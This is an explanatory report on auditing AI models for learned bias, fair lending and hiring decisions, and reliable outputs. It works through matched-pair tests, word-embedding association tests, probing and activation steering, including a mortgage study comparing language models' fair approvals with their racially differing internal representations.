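# Auditing AI for learned bias, fair decisions and reliable outputs

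## Three different questions an audit can ask

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system. Auditors test how the system behaves, check its maker's claims about it, and judge whether it complies with the law. Some auditors work for the company that built or uses the system, while third-party auditors are independent of that company. Many audits concern systems that help make decisions about people, such as who gets a bank loan or a job interview.

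People often describe these audits as looking for "bias", a word that covers several properties that need different evidence. For example, a lender might screen applications for small loans with a model, a program that has learned from past loans to predict who will repay. Its inputs are the applicant's name, income, debts and stated reason for borrowing. An auditor could ask three questions, and answering one would not answer the others: whether the model has learned to associate some names with risk, whether the lender's approvals are fair, and whether the same application would get the same, correct answer tomorrow.

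### Scores, thresholds and errors

The lender's model gives each applicant a score for how likely they are to repay. The lender then picks a threshold, approves everyone above it and refuses everyone below. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt use simulated loan data to show the trade-off in choosing a threshold in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*. A low threshold leads the lender to approve many people who default, and a high one leads it to refuse many who would have repaid. No threshold avoids both errors, because the scores of good and bad borrowers overlap.

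Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 800 of them would repay. The base rate, the share of the group that truly has the outcome the model predicts, is 80%. The lender approves the 700 applicants who meet its threshold. The names for the four possible results follow the Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, where "positive" means the applicant gets the loan.

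| | Would repay (800) | Would default (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (700) | 630 true positives | 70 false positives |
| Refused (300) | 170 false negatives | 130 true negatives |

The true positive rate is 630 out of 800, or 79%: the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan. The false positive rate is 70 out of 200, or 35%: the share of would-be defaulters who get one. (Had the lender built the model to flag defaults, "positive" would mean a flag, and the labels would swap. Readers of audit reports should check which convention is in force.)

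Overall accuracy is a poor summary of this table. The lender makes the right call on 760 applicants, or 76%, while a lender that approved everybody would be right on 80%. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives a similar example of an inbox that is 90% spam, where a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but useless. Comparing profit reverses the ranking of the two lenders. If a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $700, the figures that Wattenberg and colleagues use, the lender in the table makes $140,000 and the one that approves everybody makes $100,000. Accuracy also doesn't show who is harmed. A false negative denies a creditworthy person a loan, while a false positive loses the lender money and can leave the borrower with debt collectors and a damaged credit record.

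In practice, nobody can fill in the bottom row, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The Philadelphia Fed researchers had to estimate those outcomes. An auditor with only the lender's loan book can see that 90% of approved borrowers repaid, but cannot compute the true positive rate without a similar estimate.

### What each question is about

**Learned bias** is a systematic association or preference that a model acquired in training, whether or not it changes any decision. The lender's model could easily have one. Trained models partly mirror the statistics of their historical data, so if people with certain names defaulted more often in the past, for whatever reason, the model may score those names lower. Suppose the threshold is 60 and an unfavoured name lowers a score by two points. An applicant who would have scored 75 gets 73 and still receives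 the loan, while one who would have scored 61 gets 59 and is refused. The association is the same in both cases, but an auditor who looked only at decisions about applicants far from the threshold would miss it. Evidence of learned bias therefore has to come from the model's internal workings or from patterns in its output fine enough to show a two-point shift.

**Decision fairness** is whether decisions about people meet a stated standard of fair treatment, for groups or for one person. The standard has to be stated because standards differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative standards, which compare how people or groups fare, from non-comparative ones. Under a non-comparative standard, an applicant refused a loan because of wrong data, or for reasons nobody can explain, can have a complaint even if the lender treats everyone equally badly.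 Many formal measures compare groups, and some of them conflict. To apply any standard, the auditor needs the actual decisions and, for comparative standards, a way to tell who belongs to which group. Many measures also require data on outcomes.

In the textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that fairness is a property of actions, outputs and decision processes, and that it is meaningless to call a model fair or unfair by itself. The lender's case supports this, because the same scores lead to different approvals depending on whether the threshold is 60 or 70 and whether a loan officer can overrule the result. They also warn that passing a fairness test does not certify that a system is fair, since each test checks one criterion.

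**Output reliability** is whether outputs are repeatable, hold up under irrelevant changes to the input, and are right as often as the system's confidence implies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls these consistency, robustness and predictability. It borrows its scheme from safety-critical engineering and includes the severity of failures as a further dimension. For the lender, consistency means that an application submitted twice gets the same answer, and robustness means that rewording "to fix my car" as "for car repairs" doesn't change the decision. The third part is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the output is right. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as whether the system is correct when it is confident. If the model gives 100 applicants a 70% chance of repaying, about 70 of them should repay. A single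 default doesn't show that the 70% estimate was wrong, so testing calibration requires many cases with known outcomes, while testing consistency and robustness requires only repeated or reworded inputs.

A system can easily do well on some of these counts and still be worthless. A model that approved every application with an even reference number would be perfectly repeatable and would approve about half of every group, but it would lack validity, because its output would not measure what it is supposed to measure. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks something similar happens in hiring. Vendors of screening software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knew of none that had opened a product to an independent audit of whether it predicts job performance.

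### Bias as a shift and bias as a wrong

The definition of learned bias above is deliberately neutral, and not everybody uses the word that way. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, an encyclopedia entry, defines algorithmic bias as prejudicial, unjust, inaccurate or otherwise disparate performance tied to attributes such as race or gender. Under that definition, finding bias nearly amounts to finding a wrong. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, start instead with systematic deviation from a norm or standard. The standard may be statistical, so that a model is biased if its predictions depart from the data, or moral, so that a model is biased if it depends illegitimately on, say, a person's gender. Neither kind of bias implies the other. They add that the same code could be unbiased at one university and biased at another, because bias depends on how the code is used as well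 as on the mathematics.

Emory and Grossman (2026) make a similar point with a loaded die in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*. A gambler who secretly uses a die weighted towards six cheats the other players, but students who build an identical die cheat no one if their teacher has promised them better grades for rolling sixes by any creative means. The lender's model is like the students' die. It favours people with steady incomes and disfavours people with unpaid debts, which is what the lender bought it to do.

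Emory and Grossman's claim that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, which they define as inaccuracy in the model or the data, seems too strong. Fazelpour and Danks describe a university where racism holds back some students, so a model trained on its records correctly predicts that similar students will do worse. Using the model to allocate places could still be wrong, but an auditor who equated discrimination with error would clear it. The neutral sense of "bias" avoids this mistake, and the opposite one of treating every learned association as an injustice, because it leaves the moral question to be argued separately, about decisions.

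### Access and the matched-pair test

How an auditor can pursue any of these questions depends on access. With query access, also called black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. With internal access, also called white-box access, the auditor can also read the model's weights and activations. Weights are numbers fixed by training, and they stay the same for every applicant. An activation is the list of numbers a neural network computes at one layer while processing an input, so it differs from one application to the next. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists intermediate forms of access, such as interfaces that also reveal the probabilities behind an output. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access to documents, code and training data. They argue that auditors should disclose what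 access they had, since a clean result means less when they could see less. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum any auditor should get, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system under audit. Audits are also constrained by data and computing power, which *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats as resources alongside access. Query access also has limits that more queries cannot overcome.

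The matched-pair test is the best-known method that requires only querying the system. The auditor writes two versions of a case that differ only in a detail, usually a name, that signals a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, based on which the law or the auditor forbids unequal treatment. The auditor then submits both versions to the system and compares the decisions.

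The method is older than AI auditing. British researchers were testing employers with written applications by 1970, and during the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran audit studies of how sellers and landlords treated minority home buyers and renters. One weakness of sending people in person is that two actors are never quite alike and both know what the study is for. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided this by answering more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés in 2001 and 2002. They took distinctively White and African-American names from Massachusetts birth records and checked with people in public places in Chicago that each name conveyed the intended race. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctive in the records but not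 to the public. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American names 6.45%, a gap equal to the effect of about eight extra years of work experience.

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent most employers four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose which of each two carried the African-American name. *Testing discrimination in practice* inaccurately describes these résumés as pairs identical except for the name. An employer would presumably have noticed receiving the same résumé twice, so the researchers relied on random assignment across thousands of résumés to make the groups comparable. A model that handles each application separately cannot notice a duplicate, so the lender's auditor can use pairs that are identical except for the detail being tested.

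Suppose an auditor submits each of 1,000 loan applications twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The standard statistical test for such pairs comes from a 1947 paper by Quinn McNemar.

| | B version approved | B version refused |
|---|---|---|
| A version approved | 600 | 30 |
| A version refused | 10 | 360 |

In 960 pairs the two versions got the same decision. The other 40 are discordant pairs, in which the decisions differed. Of these, 30 favoured the A name and 10 favoured the B name. If the model favoured neither name overall, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance of a split at least this lopsided towards A is the chance of 30 or more heads in 40 tosses of a fair coin, about 0.0011. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives an exact p-value of about 0.002. McNemar's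 original shortcut squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, here 20² / 40 = 10, which the auditor compares with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The exact test is safer for small counts. *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals* (Fay, 2020) gives an example with a 9 to 2 split, where the shortcut yields p = 0.035, the shortcut with a common correction yields 0.070, and the exact test yields 0.065.

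The 960 concordant pairs drop out because approving a strong applicant under both names, or refusing a weak one under both, is no evidence that the model favors either name. An auditor who forgot the pairing and compared the two approval rates, 63% for A names and 61% for B names, as if they came from separate groups of 1,000 people, would get a p-value of about 0.36 and probably report no difference. The ordinary variation between strong and weak applicants would have hidden the effect of the name.

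Concordant pairs matter for the size of the effect. Adding 9,000 more of them to the table leaves the p-value at 0.002 but shrinks the gap in approval rates from two percentage points to 0.2. An audit that reports only the p-value omits the number most applicants would care about. Bertrand and Mullainathan reported both the p-value and the size of the effect. They counted 1,166 advertisements where the employer treated the races equally, nearly all because nobody got a callback, 111 where the employer favoured White applicants and 46 where the employer favoured African-American ones. McNemar's formula applied to 111 and 46 gives about 27, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

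The coin-toss reasoning assumes that the pairs are independent. If an auditor generates a thousand pairs from twenty basic applications, they are not independent, and the p-value will be too small. The test also detects only a net lean in one direction. If the 40 discordant pairs had split 20 and 20, the p-value would be 1, even though 40 applications got a different answer under a different name. The name may help some applicants and hurt others, or it may have no effect and the model may simply give varying answers to the same input. The auditor can check for this variation by submitting pairs of identical applications.

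The auditor varies a name, which can suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this using data on mothers' education and found little relationship. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan regard most studies of this kind as tests of blindness, meaning whether the decision-maker uses the protected attribute directly. A lender whose model ignored names but marked down certain neighbourhoods would pass such a test.

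## Finding learned bias inside a model, and testing whether decisions use it

A matched-pair test shows whether changing a name changes a decision. An auditor with access to the model's internals can also look for a learned association in the activations the model computes while reaching that decision. To show bias this way, the auditor needs evidence that the activations carry information about an attribute such as race and separate evidence that the decision depends on that information, but most internal methods provide only the first.

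### Associations between word vectors

The best-known internal test was designed for word embeddings, which predate today's language models. A word embedding is a table that assigns each word a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it in a large collection of text. Words used in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

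Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced the word-embedding association test, or WEAT, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words such as names and pleasant terms. The auditor chooses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as two kinds of job, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female words. Each target word w gets a score:

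s(w) = (average cosine between w and the words in A) − (average cosine between w and the words in B)

The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words)

Here is an invented example with two jobs in each target set and one word in each attribute set.

| Target word | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | s |
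|---|---|---|---|
| engineer (X) | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| electrician (X) | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| nurse (Y) | 0.20 | 0.46 | −0.26 |
| librarian (Y) | 0.28 | 0.42 | −0.14 |

The mean of s is 0.24 for the first two jobs and −0.20 for the other two, a difference of 0.44. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.226, so the effect size d is 1.95, close to the maximum of 2. If every score were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.95, because the difference and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. The effect size measures how cleanly the association separates the two sets of words, not how strong the association is.

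To get a p-value, the auditor divides the target words equally between X and Y in every possible way and calculates the share of divisions in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. Real tests use longer lists, but the four words here allow six divisions. The real division gives the largest difference, so p is 1/6.

Caliskan and her co-authors applied the test to GloVe, an embedding trained on web text, and reproduced a range of associations that psychologists had found in people. Some were harmless, such as those involving flowers and insects. Others concerned race and gender, and some matched the actual distribution of men and women across careers, but an embedding learns all of these in the same way.

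The result depends heavily on the word lists. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) prepared a Spanish version for *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* and found that almost all the science and art words in the existing translation were grammatically feminine, such as *ciencia* and *escultura*. In languages with grammatical gender, words of the same gender tend to have similar vectors, so the old lists mixed the effects of grammar and stereotype. The researchers replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have both a masculine and a feminine form. WEAT also systematically overestimates bias, according to a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues cited in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024).

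### Probes and directions

A language model computes a new activation for each word at every layer, drawing on the text before it, rather than keeping one fixed vector per word. The activation at the last word of a loan application can therefore carry information from the whole application, including the name at the top.

A probe tests whether a given piece of information is there. It is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that an auditor trains to predict an attribute from activations. The auditor records the activations for a few thousand applications, trains the probe on some of them to predict whether the name was typical of group A or group B, and tests it on the rest. Accuracy well above chance shows that the activations contain the information. (Poor accuracy shows less, since a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated form.)

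Suppose a lending model's last activation consists of two numbers. The first summarises the applicant's finances, and the second is +1 for a group B name and −1 for a group A name. The model approves everyone whose first number is above 4. A probe would identify the group every time, but the name would never affect a decision. Such a probe is also almost certain to succeed because the name was in the input, and a model that can repeat the applicant's name when asked must have stored it somewhere.

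*It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gendered language in prompts, separately examines where a network encodes names and language style, and which layers causally affect the output. In its experiments, the gender association of the name at the end of a message had virtually no effect on the responses. The message's writing style mattered more, so an auditor who probed only for names would have missed the larger effect.

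Another approach is to find a direction in the model's activations that represents gender. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) subtracted the model's representation of "man" from that of "woman", did the same for other pairs such as "he" and "she", and combined the differences into one gender direction for each layer. They then gave the model neutral sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" and measured how far the activation lay towards the female or male end. Any direction will spread professions out a little, so they compared the spread along the gender direction with the spread along 200 random directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, professions and sports spread out much more than chance would explain, while diseases and months did not.

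So far this is only a kind of probe. To test use, they erased the direction. If h is an activation and v the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h − (h · v) v

which leaves everything in h except the part along v. They did this at every layer while the model continued the sentences, and counted how often it made each person female, male or neither. Their polarisation score runs from 0, when all professions get the same treatment, towards 1, when the model makes some professions female and others male. It fell from 0.44 to 0.08. The model's ordinary output had depended on what they erased.

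Part of that fall may only show that the edited model mentions gender less, because the score treats all-neutral continuations the same as an even split between women and men. This possibility is worth taking seriously because *GKnow* (2026) reports that stereotypes and factual knowledge about gender are so entangled in the circuits and neurons of language models that removing neurons damages both, and that common bias benchmarks can hide the damage.

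### Group differences, features and steering

An auditor can use matched pairs to find a direction without choosing any gendered words. For each pair, the auditor subtracts the activation for the group A version from the activation for the group B version, at the same layer and the same position in the text. Averaging these differences over all the pairs gives the difference vector μ. The peculiarities of individual names mostly cancel out, leaving what the names in each group share. In the two-number model, μ is (0, 2).

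The length of μ is hard to interpret by itself. Activations tend to be larger in later layers, so a difference can grow from layer to layer just because the activations do. Bouchouchi and her colleagues corrected their scores for this by dividing by the average size of the activations.

A difference vector also doesn't show which attribute produced it. Names can differ in apparent class or age as well as race, and μ will mix all of these together. One attempt to separate such mixtures uses a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network trained to rebuild each activation from a handful of "features" chosen out of many thousands. Many features respond to something people can recognise, such as a language or a topic, and an auditor can search for features that are more active for one group. If the auditor finds none, the model may still represent the attribute, because it could be spread thinly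 over many features or the autoencoder could lack a feature for it.

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to see whether its output changes. The auditor interrupts the model at one layer, replaces the activation h with

h + α μ

and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. The multiplier α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the other way. If an approval turns into a refusal, the push caused it, because nothing else about the application has changed. That makes steering a causal test in a way that a probe is not.

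However, erasing a direction and steering along it test different things. If erasing the direction changes the output, the model was relying on the information removed. Steering adds something that was not there, so a changed output shows how the model would respond to that addition. This difference matters a great deal for the mortgage study below.

### Whether internal scores predict behaviour

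If internal scores predicted biased behaviour, an auditor could test a model once instead of doing the harder work of testing every system built on it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues noticed that much research on removing bias from embeddings assumed the scores do predict behaviour, and they tested that assumption with hundreds of trained models. They used two kinds of embedding, word2vec and fastText, and made each more or less biased by either removing certain sentences from the training text or moving the finished vectors. For each version, they measured its bias with WEAT, built a working system on it, and compared the system's errors across groups.

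One task was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer, and a system that links it to the nurse has probably followed the stereotype. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

They found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. For coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the error gap when the system used word2vec, and none when it used fastText. For English hate speech, they compared the share of abuse against men that the system caught with the share it caught against women. WEAT's correlation with that difference was positive among embeddings they had adjusted after training and negative among embeddings trained on text they had changed. They advised researchers to measure bias in the application itself.

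Katô and Miyao (2024) suspected that the comparison had not tested WEAT fairly. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, they point out that one of the WEAT word lists was about mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test was about jobs. A model could easily be biased about one and not the other. They instead took the words for WEAT from the test data, so that both measured the same bias, and repeated the experiment on 45 embeddings with different levels of bias.

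| WEAT word list | Coreference (gender) | Hate speech (gender) | Hate speech (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the test data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.23 to 0.24 |
| Standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The numbers are rank correlations between WEAT and the gap in the system's performance, and each range covers both kinds of embedding and three ways of scoring the system. A second internal measure, based on a sentiment-style classifier, had correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 for coreference. The earlier null result for coreference therefore came largely from mismatched words, but the null result for hate speech remained. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference and WEAT depend on much the same thing, the link between a job and a pronoun, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

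Even the high correlations are probably higher than an auditor would find among systems trained by different companies, because Katô and Miyao used an expanded version of the same word lists to make the embeddings more or less biased. They also warn against replacing the behavioural test, because an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still produced a coreference system with a performance gap of about 0.1.

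Bouchouchi and her colleagues applied matching to modern language models, using identical sentences for the internal and the behavioural measures. When a profession lay further towards the female end of the internal measure, the model more often made the person in it female, and the two rankings of professions agreed closely from the earliest layers. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) found a correlation of 0.55 between stereotypes in the embeddings and in the outputs of LLaMA-2-Chat, and a weaker match in BERT, an older model.

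Even when a model's internal scores rank occupations in much the same order as its outputs do, they are a poor guide to the size of the bias in those outputs. When Bouchouchi and her colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples meant to reduce gender bias, the output score for electricians went from −0.90 to −0.17, on a scale from −1 (always male) to +1 (always female). The internal scores also shrank, but they stayed above the random baseline and kept much the same order. The fine-tuning also reduced bias when the model wrote reading exercises for people learning English, from 0.28 to 0.08, but not when it wrote bedtime stories.

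This is probably the best evidence that internal measures are worth having, since an auditor who tested only the short sentences would have passed a model whose stories were still stereotyped. But the internal spread was also well above chance for the reading exercises, so the auditor could have learned from it that bias might return, but not where.

A model's internal representations can lean in the opposite direction from its answers. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examines models that take images as well as text. Internally, the models represented florists, nurses and preschool teachers as leaning female. But when the gender was unclear and the models had to choose, some or most of them, depending on the job, called these workers male. The pattern was already present before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and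 that training strengthened it. An auditor who inferred the models' behaviour from their internal representations would have got the direction of the bias wrong.

Orgad and Belinkov (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Choose Your Lenses*, which is that it is unclear how bias measured inside a model affects people. The harm is clear when a CV-screening system overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men, but not when male names lie closer than female names to career words inside the model. About a third of the gender-bias papers they reviewed reported only internal measures.

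But they also question behavioural measures. They tested a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies, and checked whether its precision gaps between men and women correlated with the share of women in each occupation in the training data. When the test set had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the correlation became negative. A weak correlation between internal and behavioural scores can therefore come from an unstable behavioural test as well as from a poor internal one.

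### Removing the stereotype before the decision

Correlations leave open whether changing the learned association would change decisions. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They asked three language models questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers, and compared the probabilities. Then they trained each model to bring the two probabilities together while keeping its other behaviour close to the original. (They call the probability gap "intrinsic" bias, although it comes from the model's answers and not from its activations.)

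For Llama-3.1, the average gap between the stereotypical answer and the other one fell from 0.560 to 0.059. The researchers then fine-tuned both the original and the edited model to make predictions from records about people, without any further attempt to make the models fair. On the Adult dataset, the models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and on German Credit they predict creditworthiness. The last two rows show the difference between women's and men's selection rates, the share of each group that gets the favourable prediction.

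| Llama-3.1 | Original | After removing the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two answers | 0.560 | 0.059 |
| Selection gap, Adult | 0.308 | 0.303 |
| Selection gap, German Credit | 0.050 | 0.118 |

In Llama, the least favourable case, removing nine-tenths of the measured stereotype reduced the selection gap on Adult by half a percentage point, while the gap on German Credit more than doubled. Across all three models, three datasets and three fairness measures, 23 of the 27 comparisons improved and four got worse. Arzaghi and her colleagues report p-values of 0.019 for both selection rates and error rates, and 0.089 for accuracy.

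Those p-values come from sign tests, which count how many comparisons improved but don't measure the size of the improvement. Most comparisons did improve, but the gains were mostly tiny. On the two datasets other than German Credit, the selection gap shrank by 0.002 to 0.011.

One likely reason is that much of the disparity comes from the training data. A plain logistic regression, with no pretraining on text, had a selection gap of 0.326 on the Adult dataset. More men than women in those records earn over $50,000, and any accurate model trained on them will learn that, whatever associations it had already learned about women and loans.

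Removing a concept can do harm. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) studied how language models handle "black" and "white", which can refer to colours or races. It found that training a model to avoid race could make it worse at recognising the racial meaning, and therefore worse at detecting bias.

### The mortgage study

The most direct comparison of internal and behavioural evidence comes from lending. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, ran both kinds of test on the same mortgage applications. They made 1,500 matched pairs of invented US applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. They differed only in the applicant's name, which was one of 15 typical of Black Americans in one application and one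 of 15 typical of White Americans in the other.

Their main model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google with 48 layers. They allowed it only two answers, approve or deny, and took whichever the model scored higher. They used the difference between the two scores to measure confidence. Approvals rose with credit scores, as they should if the model has a basic understanding of the task.

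The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name, and McNemar's test gave p = 0.83. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.5 percentage points in favour of Black names to 0.7 in favour of White names, though it may be slightly wider because the same 30 names recur throughout. The model's confidence did not differ noticeably either. Comparing confidence is a more demanding check because it can detect a small penalty even when an application is far from the approval threshold.

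The model's internal representations of the two groups did differ. Tripathy and Buckmann computed the difference vector at the final position in the text in each layer. Its length rose from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next to last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They interpret the rise as the model amplifying a racial signal, and the fall as a safeguard that keeps the signal out of the answer.

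Between layers 24 and 46, the difference grew roughly in proportion to the activations themselves. It was about 1% of their size at layer 24, where it had begun to grow, and still about 1% at layer 46, near its peak. The collapse may also be partly due to scale. Cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors, was close to 1 for the paired applications throughout but dipped slightly in the last layer. If the model had removed the difference there, the similarity should have risen.

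Next they steered the model on 100 random pairs of applications. Before steering, it had approved 32 of the applications with White names and 31 of those with Black names. Pushing the 32 White-name approvals in the Black direction at layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all of them into denials at the strongest multiplier, 40. The same push had little effect in early or late layers. Steering also had little effect on Black-name approvals pushed in the White direction and on denials in either group.

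To test whether the large differences in late layers were just accumulated noise, the researchers added the vectors from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at a multiplier of only 10, which shows that the middle layers still respond to its direction. It doesn't show that the signal is stronger in late layers, because the late vector is longer, and multiplying a long vector by 10 can produce a larger change than multiplying a short one by 40.

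As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann paired White names with other White names and Black names with other Black names. The resulting difference vectors were much shorter and much less able to reverse approvals, so swapping one name for another isn't enough to produce the effect. This control has a similar weakness, because a shorter vector with the same multiplier is a weaker intervention. Scaling the placebo vector to the same length as the real one would have made the test stricter.

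The researchers applied sparse autoencoders at four layers and ranked the features by how strongly they varied with the race associated with the name, after accounting for the financial details. None of the top features had a recognisable connection with race. The researchers suggest that information about race may be spread over many features, or that autoencoders with about 16,000 features were too small to isolate it.

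Two other models gave equal approval rates and growing internal differences as well, but responded differently to steering.

| Model | Approvals by name | Response to steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | No significant gap | Reversed approvals for White names, in middle layers |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No significant gap | Worked best on applications with Black names, in later layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No significant gap | No reliable reversals |

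In Llama, the pushes that might have worked also left the model less than 50% likely to give either of the two permitted answers, which means it had stopped doing the task. Tripathy and Buckmann attribute this to the model's smaller size and do not count it as evidence that Llama is robust.

### Potential influence and actual influence

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that audits of outputs are not enough, because a model can give fair answers while holding racial information that is capable of changing them. Much of the argument depends on the word "capable". If the two-number lending model also refused anyone whose second number was above 30, no real application would come near that threshold, because the second number is always 1 or −1.

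Steering with a multiplier of 40 adds 80 to the second number. An approved applicant from group A goes from −1 to 79 and is now refused. Steering an approved applicant from group B the other way changes the number from 1 to −79, but the applicant is still approved. Applicants whose finances were too weak are still refused when steered in either direction. The placebo has no effect because the difference vector within one group is zero. An auditor would find equal approval rates, a perfectly accurate probe, steering that works in only one direction and a placebo with no effect, even though no applicant's name had ever affected the model's decisions.

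Nobody knows whether Gemma resembles this model, but the pushes were certainly large. If the average difference between the groups is about 1% of an activation, a push forty times as large is about 40% of an activation. Even the weakest push Tripathy and Buckmann tried was five times the average difference. Individual pairs can differ by more than the average, but ordinary names seem unlikely ever to move the model that far. The matched-pair test is also a causal experiment, but at natural strength, because changing the name alters every layer by exactly as much as that name does in real use. The change of name altered the decision in 22 of 1,500 pairs, without clearly favoring either group.

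The one-way result is also weaker evidence of a hidden asymmetry than it first appears. If the difference vector simply lowers an applicant's score when added and raises it when subtracted, then pushing White-name approvals in the Black direction should produce denials, and pushing Black-name approvals in the White direction should leave them approved, which is what happened. Black-name denials unexpectedly did not become approvals when pushed in the White direction, possibly because many of those applicants had low credit scores and were already far from approval.

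The finding still shows that the middle layers of Gemma respond to something specific about the direction that separates the two sets of names. If any large disturbance produced denials, pushing approved applicants in the White direction should have produced them too, and it didn't. Parity was also fragile under changed prompts and light fine-tuning, although anyone can presumably train a model to base decisions on the names it reads. It is harder to say whether the model once made biased decisions and then learned to suppress them, because the version of Gemma without instruction training approved every application, leaving no earlier pattern of decisions to compare.

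A more direct test of actual influence would be to erase the difference from ordinary applications, as Bouchouchi and her colleagues did with gender, and see whether any decisions change, especially near the threshold. Any change would mean the model was using the information, perhaps in ways that cancelled out across the 1,500 pairs. If no decisions changed, the model probably wasn't using the information for that task, though it might for another.

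Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators could require vendors to show that adding such vectors at critical layers does not systematically change outcomes. Such a rule would need to limit the size of the vectors, based on how much activations vary among real applications. Without that limit, a vendor could fail because of activations its model never produces in practice, or pass, as Llama might have, because its model stopped working properly before its answer could change.

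## Detecting learned bias from behaviour

An auditor with only query access cannot probe or steer a model, so they must look for bias in its outputs. Direct questions about women or Black people reveal little, because developers train models to avoid stereotyped statements. But outputs can still reflect associations that they don't state. Auditors look for these with indirect tasks, many adapted from psychology, or by changing one detail of a realistic case and counting how often the decision changes.

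### Word-association prompts

The Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ, consists of short scenes about people from different groups, each followed by a question such as who committed a crime. When a scene doesn't contain the answer, the correct response is that there is not enough information. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 gave that response to 98% of these ambiguous questions. The model also showed little bias on two other standard tests.

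They then gave the model a task with no neutral option. The prompt listed words in random order, half about family and half about careers, and told the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is

(share of family words given to Julia) + (share of career words given to Ben) − 1

and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no lean. If the model writes "Julia" after three of seven family words and "Ben" after six of seven career words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of words each name received, which would give 0.35 here. The two versions agree when both names receive the same number of words.)

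Bai and her colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found a bias on 19 of them. In one response about race, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones, for a bias score of 1. In another about school subjects, it paired five of seven sciences with "boy" and five of seven humanities with "girl", for a score of 0.43. The larger models tended to have higher scores.

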